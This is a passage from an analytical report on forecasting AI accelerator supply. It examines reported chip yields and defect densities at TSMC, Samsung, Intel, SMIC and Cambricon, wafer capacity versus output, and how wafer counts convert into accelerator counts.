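The H100 also uses only five of its six memory connections and 50 of its 60 megabytes of shared cache. If Nvidia could disable any one of the six connections, and if the memory and cache circuits made up 30% of the die, the share of dies it could sell at a D0 of 0.1 would rise to about 83%.

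Twelve spare SMs are far more than a chip needs to cover random defects at these densities. Some of the surplus probably covers SMs that work but run too slowly or use too much power. A new product also needs some margin in case early yields are poor.

Cerebras, a US company that makes a single processor from almost a whole wafer, depends entirely on spare cores. Its WSE-3 measures 46,225 mm², so at a D0 of 0.1 each one would have about 46 defects, and none would be defect-free. Cerebras builds about 970,000 cores on each wafer and sells the product with 900,000. Extra links in the grid of cores let it route data around the dead ones. Each defect destroys one core of about 0.05 mm², so 46 defects would use up 46 of the 70,000 spares. Cerebras could therefore report a yield close to 100%, and nobody could work out the foundry's defect density from that figure.

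Salvage also distorts the conversion from yield to D0 for ordinary accelerators. If the true D0 is 0.10 and a company reports that 67% of its H100-sized dies are good, counting salvaged ones, a reader who assumes those dies are all faultless will calculate a D0 of 0.05 from the Poisson formula.

### TSMC and Samsung

TSMC gives no percentage when it compares N2's yield with that of its older processes, or when it describes "excellent progress" on N2 yield in its annual report for 2025. The 60% to 70% figure circulating for N2 comes from the same Korean report that put Samsung's yield in the mid-50s, and that report does not name the chip.

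The gap between the two companies could come from die size alone. Yields of 55% on a 150 mm² die and 65% on a 108 mm² die both imply a D0 of 0.40. Phone processors vary in size by at least that much, so it isn't possible to tell from the report which foundry has fewer defects.

Estimates of Samsung's yields also disagree. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Starts Exynos 2600 Mass Production, Yield Estimated to Reach 50%* (2025) cites a September 2025 estimate of 50% for SF2, up from about 30% early that year, and notes that the estimate is for a phone processor. Sohail, in *Samsung's 2nm GAA Yield Evaluations From One Investment Firm*, reports an estimate below 40%, published soon after one of 50%. SamMobile (2026) puts the yield at about 20% in the second half of 2025, rising to perhaps 60% for some chips by March.

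A year later the estimates were higher but still about 20 percentage points apart. *三星电子2纳米良率接近60%，剑指台积电力争科技巨头订单* (鲍) relays a claim by industry insiders on 28 September 2026 that SF2's yield was close to 60%. *퀄컴-삼성 '2나노' 수주 막판 불발…수율 높였지만 '가격'서 엇갈렸다* (조) mentions estimates of around 70%. *Американская фабрика Samsung начинает выпуск 2 нм чипов* (CNews, 2026) gives about 80%, attributing this to recent data from the factory.

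Notebookcheck's *Samsung Foundry 2 nm yields improve remarkably with some major caveats* guesses that the reported yields refer to a phone chip of around 150 mm². At that size, yields of 60%, 70% and 80% imply defect densities of 0.34, 0.24 and 0.15 per cm². A phone maker gets a third more good chips per wafer at 80% than at 60%. On an 814 mm² accelerator, the same range of defect densities would mean yields from 6% to 30%, so a forecast of SF2 accelerator output based on these reports is uncertain by almost a factor of five, before counting partly defective chips that can still be sold.

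### Intel 18A

Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told a conference in November 2026 that 18A yields had reached 70%. He did not name the chip. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* points out that he also did not say whether this meant dies that function, dies that also meet speed and power targets, or dies that Intel can sell. Tom's Hardware thinks the first is most likely.

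Tan's 70% is hard to reconcile with BlueFin's July estimate, reported in TechSpot, that 18A's defect density (D0) was near 0.1. At a D0 of 0.1, a 70% yield would require a die of 357 mm². Intel's main 18A product, the compute die of a laptop processor, is closer to 100 mm² and should yield 90% at that density. If the 70% refers to a 100 mm² die and random defects cause all the losses, D0 is 0.36.

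Both could also be right if about 23% of dies fail for reasons that defect density leaves out, such as missing their speed targets. The two readings give very different yields for accelerators. An 814 mm² die on 18A would yield 5% with a D0 of 0.36, but 34% with a D0 of 0.1 and a fixed loss of 23%.

Intel's claims about how fast its yields are improving are easier to interpret now that there is an end point. TrendForce's *Intel 18A Yields Up 7%–8% Monthly as 2H26 Customers Expected* (2026) quotes Tan as saying in May that yields were improving by 7% to 8% a month, and Intel had already mentioned 7% in late 2025. Particle News' *Intel's 18A process suffers sub-10% yields on Panther Lake chips* summarises a leak from the summer of 2025 that put the yield of the Panther Lake laptop processor at 5% to 10%. Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, disputed that figure.

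If yield had started at 10% and grown by 7% of itself each month, it would have reached only 28% after 15 months. If Intel had instead cut the share of failed dies by 7% each month, yield would have reached 70%, or 73% from a 20% start, so this result hardly depends on whether the leak was accurate. The second reading fits Tan's number and is probably what Intel meant.

A published defect density (D0) would avoid the problem of die area, but it can also be ambiguous. Intel's David Zinsner said at a Deutsche Bank conference that defects on 14A, the process after 18A, were falling at the fastest pace since the company's 22 nm process. TrendForce (2026) cites the caveat that inspection has improved in the 16 years between the two processes, so what Intel counts as a defect may have changed.

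### SMIC, Huawei and Cambricon

Most yield figures for SMIC are for AI chips made on N+2, and the best-known is for Huawei's Ascend 910C, which contains two large compute dies. In February 2025 the Financial Times cited industry sources who put the chip's yield at nearly 40%, according to Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*. TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025), citing the same report, adds that the yield had been 20% a year earlier and that Huawei was aiming for 60%. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) gives a lower estimate of about 30%, made in May 2025 by an analyst at Mizuho Securities.

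Epoch AI estimates that each of the 910C's dies measures about 665 mm². If 40% is the share of single dies with no fault, the defect density (D0) is 0.14 defects per cm². If it is the share of dies that Huawei can sell, and half of each die can tolerate faults as assumed for the H100, D0 is 0.28. If it is the share of pairs in which both dies work, with no testing before pairing, D0 is 0.07. That is lower than TSMC reported for N7 after three quarters of volume production, so this reading is unlikely for a fab without EUV. Many of the 910C's dies also reportedly came from TSMC, so a yield figure for the chip may not describe SMIC's production.

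Huawei cut the dies to about 400 mm² for its next accelerator, the Ascend 950. If SMIC's defect density (D0) stayed at 0.14, the smaller dies alone would raise the yield from 40% to 58%, two points short of Huawei's 60% target.

The lowest recent yield figure for N+2 is for Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer that also depends on SMIC. In late 2025 Bloomberg reported that only about 20% of Cambricon's largest dies passed. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* explains that the rest might have a defect or miss a speed or voltage target, and that Cambricon could sell some of them as lower-grade products. TechRadar's *This Chinese chip giant is boosting production* applies the 20% to both of the company's main chips, the Siyuan 590 and 690, and calls only one in five usable. The figure is doubtful for the 690, since TrendForce relays reports that its mass production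 had slipped from the end of 2025 to the second half of 2026.

None of these accounts gives a die area, and a 20% yield implies a D0 of 0.40 on a 400 mm² die but 0.20 on an 800 mm² one. It also matters whether the 20% includes salvaged dies. Cambricon planned to make 300,000 of the two Siyuan chips in 2026. With one die per chip and a sellable yield of 20%, it would need 1.5 million gross dies. If 20% is instead the share of faultless dies, and half of each die's area can tolerate faults, 45% would be sellable and Cambricon would need only 670,000 gross dies.

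N+3 has no published yield percentage. In Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*, an analyst at TechInsights expects "significant yield challenges" because SMIC prints such closely spaced wires with DUV. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concludes that N+3 works for phone processors but will have low yields on large AI dies. In *The $100 Billion Question* (2026), the firm suggests using smaller dies and advanced packaging to reach reasonable yields, so TechInsights' pessimism applies more to large single dies than to the process.

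The table collects the latest usable statements. The last column gives the Poisson D0 if the percentage means dies with no fault.

| Process | Yield or D0 | Date | Source | Chip | Implied D0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N3 | No percentage; N2 has matched its defect standard | May 2026 | Company statement | – | Not possible |
| TSMC N2 | 60–70% | Apr 2026 | Press report, in TrendForce | Not named | Not possible |
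| Intel 18A | 70% | Nov 2026 | Company statement, in Tom's Hardware | Not named | 0.36 if 100 mm² |
| Intel 18A | D0 near 0.1 | Jul 2026 | Analyst estimate, in TechSpot | – | 0.1 |
| Samsung SF2 | Nearly 60% | Sep 2026 | Leak, in 鲍 | Probably a phone processor | 0.34 if 150 mm² |
| Samsung SF2 | About 80% | Sep 2026 | Leak, in CNews | Not named | 0.15 if 150 mm² |
| SMIC N+2 | Nearly 40% | Feb 2025 | Leak, in Tsai and Li | Ascend 910C, 665 mm² dies | 0.14 |
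| SMIC N+2 | About 30% | May 2025 | Analyst estimate, in TechNode | Ascend 910C, 665 mm² dies | 0.18 |
| SMIC N+2 | About 20% | Late 2025 | Press report, in Tom's Hardware | Cambricon's largest dies | Not possible |
| SMIC N+3 | No percentage; low on large dies | Mar 2026 | Analyst opinion, from TechInsights | – | Not possible |

### Who gains from a yield figure

A foundry looking for customers benefits from reports of high yields. Tan gave the 70% figure while Intel was trying to attract outside customers to its factories, and the figure of nearly 60% at Samsung leaked just after Qualcomm had confirmed that TSMC would make both of its new 2 nm processors. Buyers, however, can use reports of poor yields to bargain for lower prices. An anonymous figure could come from either side, though there is no public evidence that any particular leak came from a buyer.

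Public companies can be sued over false statements to investors, so their executives tend to be vague on earnings calls. Intel (2026) told investors in its second-quarter remarks that 18A yields "continue to track ahead of expectations", but did not say what those expectations were.

Statements about yield are more useful when they hurt the speaker. In October 2025, Intel's CFO, David Zinsner, said that 18A yields were adequate for supply but too low for the profit margins Intel wanted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's pivotal 18A process is making steady progress but still lags behind*. He expected them to reach an industry-acceptable level in 2027. A yield of 70% in November 2026 fits that timetable.

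Outsiders can test yield claims against prices, because a customer who buys whole wafers cares about the cost of each good die. 鲍 gives about $30,000 for a TSMC N2 wafer. A wafer holds about 417 dies of 150 mm², so at a yield of 65% each good die costs $111. To match that, a Samsung wafer would have to cost about $27,700 at a yield of 60%, but only $18,500 at 40%. A confirmed contract price, once adjusted for differences in speed and power, would be good evidence of Samsung's real yield. So far there is only 조's account that Samsung and Qualcomm got as far as negotiating over price and that Qualcomm wanted to pay less than Samsung would accept.

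Shipments are a better check when the designer sells little besides accelerators. Cambricon had revenue of 6.5 billion yuan in 2025, and TechRadar puts its expected output that year at roughly 142,000 accelerators, or about 46,000 yuan of revenue each. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* reports revenue of 6 billion yuan for the first half of 2026. At the same revenue per accelerator, Cambricon would have sold about 131,000 in those six months, and would need to sell almost three times as many in the second half to reach its target of 500,000. If newer chips sell for more, the first-half count would be even lower. Low yields could explain the shortfall, but so could a shortage of wafers or memory.

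Profit margins are much weaker evidence of yields for Chinese chips. Tom's Hardware doubted a report of 20% yields on Huawei's Ascend 910B, an earlier accelerator, because production at that level would make no financial sense (*Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields*). The Financial Times later reported the same 20% yield for early 2024 and said the Ascend line had lost money until yields reached 40%. Huawei had few alternatives and kept producing. In 2025, the year of the 20% report, Cambricon made a net profit of 2.1 billion yuan, about 32% of its revenue, because Chinese buyers have limited access to Nvidia's chips. SMIC's gross margin of 25.3% in the second quarter of 2026 covers all its factories, most of which make older and simpler chips, so it cannot confirm or refute any yield figure for N+2.

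### What a yield figure needs before it enters a forecast

A forecaster needs to know six things about a yield percentage:

- the process, by its full name, and the chip
- the area of the die
- which stage it covers: wafers, dies or finished packages
- whether it counts dies with units switched off, and dies that work but miss their speed or power targets
- the month it refers to, since yields on a new process can double within a year
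- who released it, and whether that person had access to factory data

Almost no published figure comes with all six. The 40% figure for the Ascend 910C has a process, a chip, an approximate area and a date, but no definition of a good die, so its D0 could be 0.14 or 0.28. Tan's 70% has a process, a date and a well-informed source, but lacks the rest.

A forecaster estimating output of the same chip can multiply the published yield percentage by gross dies per wafer, as long as the percentage counts sellable dies. This requires the die area but not the defect density (D0). Applying the percentage to a different chip requires D0, and therefore the full list of information needed to calculate it. If an item is missing, the forecast should give the range of yields that the missing item allows. For an H100-sized die on 18A, that range is 5% to 34% before salvage.

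## Wafer starts, capacity and finished wafers

Yield and die size determine how many working dies come from each finished wafer. The supply identity also includes the number of finished wafers, which foundries don't publish for individual processes. Forecasters usually start from a monthly capacity figure instead, which can overstate a fast-growing line's annual output by a factor of two or more.

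### Capacity, starts and output

Company reports and forecasts use five terms:

- Installed capacity is the number of wafers a month that a factory's machines can process in normal running.
- Wafer starts per month (WSPM) is the number of blank wafers that enter production.
- Finished wafers are those that complete the last step in the fab during the period, usually after starting several months earlier.
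- Shipped wafers are those that the foundry delivers to customers and records as sales.
- Utilisation is the share of installed capacity in use.

Analysts also quote capacity in wafer starts per month, so a figure in that unit may exceed the number of wafers actually started. SMIC's utilisation was only 68.1% in the first quarter of 2023, according to Tom's Hardware, so treating its capacity as its output would have overstated that quarter's output by 47%.

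Utilisation can fall even when a factory makes as many wafers as before. SMIC (2022) reported that its utilisation fell five percentage points to 92.1% in the third quarter of 2022, when demand weakened, some fabs stopped for annual maintenance, and the company added capacity for 32,000 wafers a month. Utilisation can also exceed 100%, because capacity is an estimate and a factory can make more than estimated. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, reported 102.8% for the second quarter of 2026.

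SMIC calculates utilisation by dividing finished wafers by its estimated capacity for the quarter, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's results. For the third quarter of 2026, SMIC reported capacity of 1.117 million wafers a month and utilisation of 97.3%. Multiplying the two over three months gives 3.26 million finished wafers, but SMIC sold 3.03 million, 7% fewer. The same calculation for the previous quarter also gives a figure 7% above sales. This constant gap suggests SMIC estimates its quarterly capacity in some other way, rather than that unsold wafers are piling up.

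SMIC's shipments rose 5.7% between those two quarters, while capacity rose 1.9% and utilisation rose from 93.7% to 97.3%, a relative increase of 3.8%. Two thirds of the growth therefore came from using existing machines more fully. With utilisation at 97.3%, SMIC has little room to repeat this, so further growth has to come mainly from new capacity.

### Why a year-end figure overstates the year

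Forecasts often quote capacity for the end of a year because foundries and analysts set targets that way. In an invented example, a production line always runs full and has a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month throughout one year. The next year, the foundry raises monthly capacity by 5,000 wafers every month, so it is 25,000 in January and 80,000 in December.

Multiplying December's capacity by 12 gives 960,000 wafers. Adding up the 12 monthly figures gives the number the line starts that year, 630,000, so the first number is 52% too high. The year's output of packaged chips is lower still, because wafers started late in the year don't become chips until the next one. The table shows this output, counted in wafers before yield losses, for three cycle times from wafer start to finished package.

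| What the forecaster counts | Wafers |
|---|---|
| December capacity × 12 | 960,000 |
| Wafers started during the year | 630,000 |
| Wafers in packaged chips, three-month cycle | 465,000 |
| Wafers in packaged chips, six-month cycle | 345,000 |
| Wafers in packaged chips, eight-month cycle | 290,000 |

Epoch AI collects analysts' estimates of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, which range from 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and from 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. It draws a straight line between the two dates to estimate capacity in each month. The midpoints give about 650,000 wafers of capacity during 2025, whereas multiplying the end-of-2025 midpoint by 12 gives 840,000.

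### Eight months against three

JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend processor, while TSMC takes about three months on similar nodes (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, 2026). To become packaged chips in the same calendar year, wafers must be started by the end of September with a three-month cycle, but by the end of April with an eight-month cycle. On these estimates, any capacity that SMIC added after April 2026 will not raise Ascend output until 2027.

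The delay between starting a wafer and delivering its chips matters most while a line is growing. A new line that starts 10,000 wafers a month from January delivers chips from 90,000 wafers in its first year with a three-month cycle, but from only 40,000 with an eight-month cycle. From the second year, both deliver chips from 120,000 wafers a year. The slower line also has 80,000 unfinished wafers at any time, compared with 30,000 for the faster line, which ties up money and slows yield learning.

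The three-month estimate for TSMC looks short for an accelerator. According to ASML, making a modern chip can take up to four months. Epoch AI allows another one to four weeks to test the wafer and cut it up, and about eight weeks for CoWoS packaging, final assembly and testing. The total is six months or more for a chip like Rubin. The three-month estimate may be for simpler chips on an older process, or may cover only the time in the fab. If so, Ascend production is still slower than its TSMC equivalent, but the gap is much smaller than the estimates of eight and three months suggest.

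Multi-patterning accounts for only part of SMIC's eight months. Cutress's mask counts suggest that doing without EUV adds roughly 40% to a process like N5, which would extend a three-month cycle to just over four months. The rest is probably time wafers spend queuing for machines, which grows when the machines run near their limit, or time dies spend waiting for packaging or HBM.

### Machine time per wafer

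A fab's capacity depends on what it makes, because each exposure of a wafer takes time on a lithography machine and some processes need more exposures than others. A fab with enough lithography machines for 8 million exposures a month can make 100,000 wafers a month on a process with 80 exposures per wafer, but only about 73,000 on one with 110.

An EUV exposure takes longer than a DUV exposure, and a fab's bottleneck may be a machine other than its lithography machines. Multi-patterning also needs extra deposition and etching, so a foundry that buys more lithography machines may still have too few etching machines.

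SMIC's prices are consistent with a higher production cost per wafer. It charges 40% to 50% more than TSMC for 5 nm and 7 nm-class wafers, according to industry sources cited by the Financial Times. Tom's Hardware attributes the premium to multi-patterning with DUV, but part of it could also come from SMIC being the only Chinese foundry that mass-produces such wafers.

A wafer start at SMIC therefore takes more machine time than one on a comparable EUV process. The wafer often holds less logic too, since an N+3 wafer has about half as many logic transistors as an N3E wafer.

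Foundries can also convert lines from one process to another, although they lose some output while they move and install machines. TSMC plans to convert N5-family factories to N3, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026), a German report on the company's results. N3 needs more exposures than N5. If N3 took a third more machine time per wafer, a line that made 20,000 N5 wafers a month would make 15,000 on N3. A forecaster who added the new N3 capacity to an old figure for N5 would count the same factory twice.

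Foundries also shift capacity for commercial reasons. TSMC's finance chief expects better allocation of capacity between nodes to offset part of the cost of starting 2 nm production, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ*. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told reporters that the company changed its allocation in the third quarter of 2026 because orders from Chinese customers were growing faster than the rest. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) also quotes Zhao's forecast of a severe capacity shortage in 2027 that would last until at least the middle of 2028. In such a shortage, foundries have good reason to move lines towards their most profitable products, so a process's capacity from a year earlier is a poor guide to its current capacity.

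### SMIC's totals

SMIC reports wafers in "8-inch equivalents" because some of its factories use 200 mm (8-inch) wafers and others use 300 mm (12-inch) wafers. A 300 mm wafer has (300 ÷ 200)² = 2.25 times the area, and SMIC's *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026) gives 2.25 as its conversion rate. This is consistent with SMIC's other figures. AnySilicon (2026) reports that the company added about 8,000 12-inch wafers a month in the second quarter, which equals 18,000 8-inch wafers, and total monthly capacity rose by 19,000 8-inch equivalents, from 1.078 million to 1.097 million.

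SMIC reports wafer sales in 8-inch equivalents, while TSMC reports shipments in 12-inch equivalents. In the third quarter of 2026 SMIC sold 3.03 million wafers and TSMC shipped 4.48 million, which would put SMIC at 68% of TSMC's volume if the units were ignored. In 12-inch equivalents SMIC sold 1.35 million, or 30% of TSMC's volume.

Even in the right unit, SMIC's total does not show how many accelerators it produces. The company divides its wafer revenue by wafer size, region and end market, but not by process. Twelve-inch wafers brought in 78.9% of wafer revenue in the third quarter, but that includes wafers made on 28 nm and older processes as well as on N+2 and N+3. 凤凰网 calculates average revenue of about $1,008 per 8-inch equivalent, or roughly $2,270 per 12-inch wafer, compared with about $7,200 at TSMC in late 2025. SMIC's volume must therefore come overwhelmingly from older processes,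 and outsiders have to estimate its advanced capacity from other evidence.

### TSMC's revenue shares

TSMC publishes its total wafer shipments and each node's share of wafer revenue, which is almost enough to work out how many wafers it ships at each node. In the fourth quarter of 2025 it shipped 3.961 million wafers, and 3 nm contributed 28% of wafer revenue, according to TSMC's *Operating Results Review*.

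A 3 nm wafer costs far more than an average one, so 3 nm's 28% share of revenue represents a smaller share of wafers. Taking 28% of 3.961 million wafers would give 1.1 million 3 nm wafers, nearly three times Epoch AI's estimate.

Readers may also apply the shares to total revenue instead of wafer revenue. Press reports encourage this mistake; Hardwareluxx, for example, describes the N3 family's share as a third of total revenue. TSMC also earns money from packaging and from smaller services such as making masks. Its managers said packaging was approaching 10% of revenue, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Total revenue in the fourth quarter was $33.73 billion, and 28% of that is $9.4 billion. Epoch AI uses $8.01 billion for the 28% share, which implies that wafers brought in about $28.6 billion, or 85% of the total.

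### From revenue to wafers

Epoch AI converts the 3 nm figure into wafers with one division:

**wafers shipped = wafer revenue from the node ÷ average price per wafer**

For the fourth quarter of 2025, this gives $8.01 billion ÷ $20,000, or about 400,000 wafers. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated 385,000, 4% less.

The price is the weakest input because TSMC doesn't publish its prices. Epoch gives a median of $20,000 and a range of $17,000 to $22,000. The low price gives 471,000 wafers and the high price 364,000, which are 18% above and 9% below the estimate at the median price. TSMC rounds the share to a whole percentage point, which adds an error of less than 2%.

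SemiAnalysis's figure implies an average price of about $20,800. Epoch suggests the gap arises because it uses one fixed price for every quarter, whereas TSMC's real average changes with the mix of N3 variants and customers. Large customers may negotiate discounts, and an early version of a process can cost more than a mature one. If the true average was above $20,000, Epoch's method overcounts wafers.

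| Quarter of 2025 | Epoch AI's estimate | SemiAnalysis's estimate | Price implied by SemiAnalysis's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 244,000 | 215,000 | $22,700 |
| Second | 302,000 | 285,000 | $21,200 |
| Third | 332,000 | 300,000 | $22,100 |
| Fourth | 400,000 | 385,000 | $20,800 |

Epoch's count is higher in all four quarters, and 8% higher over the year, so its median price is probably about 8% too low, unless SemiAnalysis's counts are too low. The implied price also rises and falls without a trend, which is more likely to reflect errors in one or both estimates than real changes in TSMC's prices. An 8% difference is small enough for most forecasts of accelerator supply, where yield is usually much less certain.

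The 400,000 wafers are those that TSMC shipped, and they include every 3 nm product, from phone processors to AI chips. TSMC (2025) reports that "shipments of 3-nanometer accounted for 23% of total wafer revenue" in the third quarter of that year. TSMC started most of these wafers in the previous quarter, and those for AI chips reach customers as finished accelerators two to three months later.

### TSMC in the third quarter of 2026

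TSMC's revenue rose to $46.72 billion in the third quarter of 2026. According to The Tribune's *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion* (2026), 3 nm contributed 33% of wafer revenue, 5 nm 28%, 7 nm 10% and 2 nm 8%.

If wafers again brought in 85% of the total, wafer revenue was $39.7 billion, including $13.1 billion from 3 nm. TSMC also raised wafer prices by more than 5%, according to Zeng (2026), *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion*, a forecast from the market researcher IDC. At $21,000 a wafer, the 3 nm revenue corresponds to 624,000 wafers.

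This result is suspiciously high. It equals 208,000 wafers a month, while Zeng gives TSMC's 3 nm capacity target as 165,000 a month, or 495,000 a quarter. To earn $13.1 billion from 495,000 wafers, TSMC would have had to charge about $26,500 each, well above Epoch's price range even if that range is raised by 5%.

Several factors may all contribute. TSMC may have raised prices by much more than 5%. Packaging has probably grown as a share of revenue, which would leave less for wafers. If wafers brought in 80% of revenue and 3 nm wafers cost $23,100, the wafer count would fall to 534,000. TSMC may also have beaten the target that Zeng reported in March, perhaps by using N5 lines for N3. A range of 500,000 to 625,000 covers these possibilities and would mean growth of 25% to 56% since the end of 2025.

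| TSMC process family | Share of wafer revenue, Q4 2025 | Wafers, Q4 2025 | Share of wafer revenue, Q3 2026 | Wafers, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nm | – | – | 8% | About 105,000 |
| 3 nm | 28% | 400,000 | 33% | 500,000–625,000 |
| 5 nm | 35% | 576,000 | 28% | About 600,000 |

The 2 nm estimate uses 鲍's price of about $30,000 for an N2 wafer, and the 5 nm estimate adds 5% to Epoch's median of $17,500. The 5 nm share of wafer revenue fell by a fifth, but total wafer revenue grew so much that the number of 5 nm wafers probably stayed about level. A forecaster who read the falling share as falling production would wrongly conclude that TSMC was making fewer wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell, which uses a process in the 5 nm family.

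### Industry-wide estimates

Trade associations and market researchers publish capacity figures that cover more than the revenue-based estimates do. SEMI (2025), the association of chip equipment and materials suppliers, put world capacity for 7 nm and below at 982,000 wafers a month in 2025. It forecast 1.16 million for 2026 and 1.4 million for 2028.

Epoch AI estimates a world total of 1.085 million 3 nm and 5 nm wafers for the last quarter of 2025, or about 362,000 a month, by dividing TSMC's volume by an assumed 90% market share. SEMI's figure is 2.7 times as large. Some of the gap comes from 7 nm-class lines, which SEMI includes and Epoch leaves out, and some from the difference between capacity and shipments. Epoch may also underestimate production by companies other than TSMC, since Intel makes large numbers of processors in its own factories. These wafers don't necessarily go into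 accelerators, so SEMI's forecast is safer as a guide to growth, about 18% in 2026, than as a starting point for counting AI chips.

A growth rate is harder to use without a starting figure. In May 2026 TSMC projected that its capacity for 2 nm and A16 would grow by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026* (2026). Two years at that rate multiply capacity by 2.9, but TrendForce gives no wafer count for 2026. N2 capacity is rising quickly during 2026, so multiplying December's capacity by 2.9 would give a much higher result for 2028 than multiplying the year's average. The invented line above averaged 52,500 wafers a month and ended the year at 80,000. After two years of 70% growth, it would reach about 152,000 starting from the average, or 231,000 starting from the December figure.

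## Turning wafer counts into accelerator counts

TSMC's revenue shows roughly how many wafers it finishes at each node, but many of those wafers become phone and computer processors. To turn wafers into an accelerator count, a forecaster has to estimate how many accelerators one wafer can supply, what share of the wafers goes to accelerator designers, and whether packagers have enough capacity and memory to use all the dies. Epoch AI has published a model of these steps for four US designers: Nvidia, AMD, Google (TPUs) and Amazon (Trainium). According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, the data stop at the end of 2025, so a forecaster needs other evidence for later quarters.

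### Epoch's formulas

Epoch AI starts from accelerators and works back to components. It estimates how many accelerators of each type a designer produced in a quarter, then calculates what they must have used:

**logic wafers = units ÷ (accelerators' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)**

**CoWoS wafers = units ÷ (packages per CoWoS wafer × packaging yield)**

**HBM spending = units × gigabytes per accelerator × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield**

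Dividing a wafer's gross dies by the number of compute dies in each accelerator gives the number of accelerators the wafer could supply before yield losses. For a two-die design, a wafer with 60 gross dies could supply 30. Packaging yield appears in every formula because a failed package usually ruins the dies and memory inside it. Epoch measures high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in dollars because the best figures for total supply are in dollars. Micron put the HBM market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

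TSMC and the designers don't disclose yields, so Epoch takes them from analysts and press reports. It gives each uncertain input a range, then runs the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn at random from those ranges (Monte Carlo simulation). Epoch considers die yields of 50% to 85% typical at advanced nodes, with larger dies at the lower end.

The effect of a wrong yield depends on whether the forecaster is calculating wafers from accelerators or the reverse. Suppose Epoch assumed a die yield of 60% when the true figure was 80%. Its accelerator count would still be right, because it comes mostly from sales revenue, but its estimate of logic wafers would be a third too high. A forecaster who made the same mistake starting from a correct wafer count would predict a quarter too few accelerators.

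### Ten thousand wafers

Running the logic formula forwards converts a number of wafers into a number of accelerators. An accelerator like Nvidia's Rubin has two compute dies, each 26 mm by 33 mm, the reticle limit. With a 3 mm edge loss, the usual dies-per-wafer formula gives 56, while the best position of the grid fits 64, in rows of 4, 8, 10, 10, 10, 10, 8 and 4. Sixty is a fair middle value.

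1. Ten thousand wafers hold 600,000 gross dies.
2. At a die yield of 67%, 402,000 of them pass.
3. Two dies go into each accelerator, so the packager can assemble 201,000.
4. At a packaging yield of 95%, 191,000 accelerators work, or about 19 per wafer.

The 67% yield is close to the middle of Epoch's range. It is also close to the share of H100-sized dies that Nvidia could probably sell, including salvaged ones, at a defect density of 0.1 per cm². Counting only defect-free dies, which make up 42% at this size, would lower the result to 120,000.

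The next table shows the same 10,000 wafers at other yields. Epoch's range for the established version of CoWoS is 95% to 99%, and the 90% column is an assumption for a newly launched package.

| Die yield | Packaging yield 90% | Packaging yield 95% | Packaging yield 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 135,000 | 142,500 | 148,500 |
| 67% | 181,000 | 191,000 | 199,000 |
| 85% | 229,500 | 242,000 | 252,500 |

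Die yield affects the estimate most. Raising it from 50% to 85% multiplies output by 1.7, while raising the number of gross dies from 56 to 64 adds 14% and going from the worst packaging yield to the best adds 10%. A 1% relative change in any of these inputs changes the result by 1%, so the ranking depends only on how uncertain each input is. If the true die yield were known, the other two inputs would matter about equally.

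In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, written for SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) calculate that TSMC could make about 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs, or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7, if it moved a quarter of the 437,000 3 nm wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 to accelerators. This outside estimate works out to 6.4 Rubins per wafer, a third of the 19 above.

Yield alone could explain the gap only if it were about 22%, far below Epoch's range. Part of the explanation is probably that a rack of Rubin GPUs also contains processors, switches and networking chips that TSMC makes on 3 nm wafers. If 42% of the GPU dies were usable, a wafer would supply 12 Rubins, and the figure of 6.4 would follow if nearly half of the wafers went to the other chips. The published article doesn't give the assumptions, so this is a guess. But a forecaster should decide early whether the wafers have to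 supply GPUs alone or everything in the rack.

### The scarcest input

The 201,000 packages in this example also need CoWoS wafers and memory. Epoch estimates the interposer's size from the layout of its compute dies and memory stacks, treating each stack as 11 mm square. Two reticle-sized dies end to end, with four stacks along each long side, cover 48 mm by 66 mm. With a narrow border, about 14 interposers fit on a 300 mm wafer. The packager therefore needs about 14,400 CoWoS wafers and 1.6 million HBM stacks.

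An accelerator of this kind thus uses more CoWoS wafers than logic wafers. In March 2026, Zeng (2026) reported that TSMC was aiming for a monthly capacity of 165,000 wafers at 3 nm and 125,000 for CoWoS. If all the CoWoS capacity went to this design, it could package the dies from only about 87,000 logic wafers a month, or 53% of the planned 3 nm capacity.

Suppose instead that the packager has only 12,000 CoWoS wafers and the memory makers deliver 1.5 million HBM stacks. Each input then allows a different number of accelerators:

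- The logic wafers are enough for 191,000.
- The HBM stacks are enough for 178,000.
- The CoWoS wafers are enough for 160,000.

Supply is therefore 160,000 accelerators, and raising the die yield from 67% to 85% would not increase it. Adding 20% more CoWoS wafers would raise output by only 12%, because the packager would then run out of memory.

Die yield is therefore the most important uncertainty only while logic wafers are scarce. Packaging yield affects output whichever input is in short supply. In this example, raising packaging yield from 95% to 99% would add 4% to the supply of accelerators without any more wafers or memory.

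### What accelerators used in 2025

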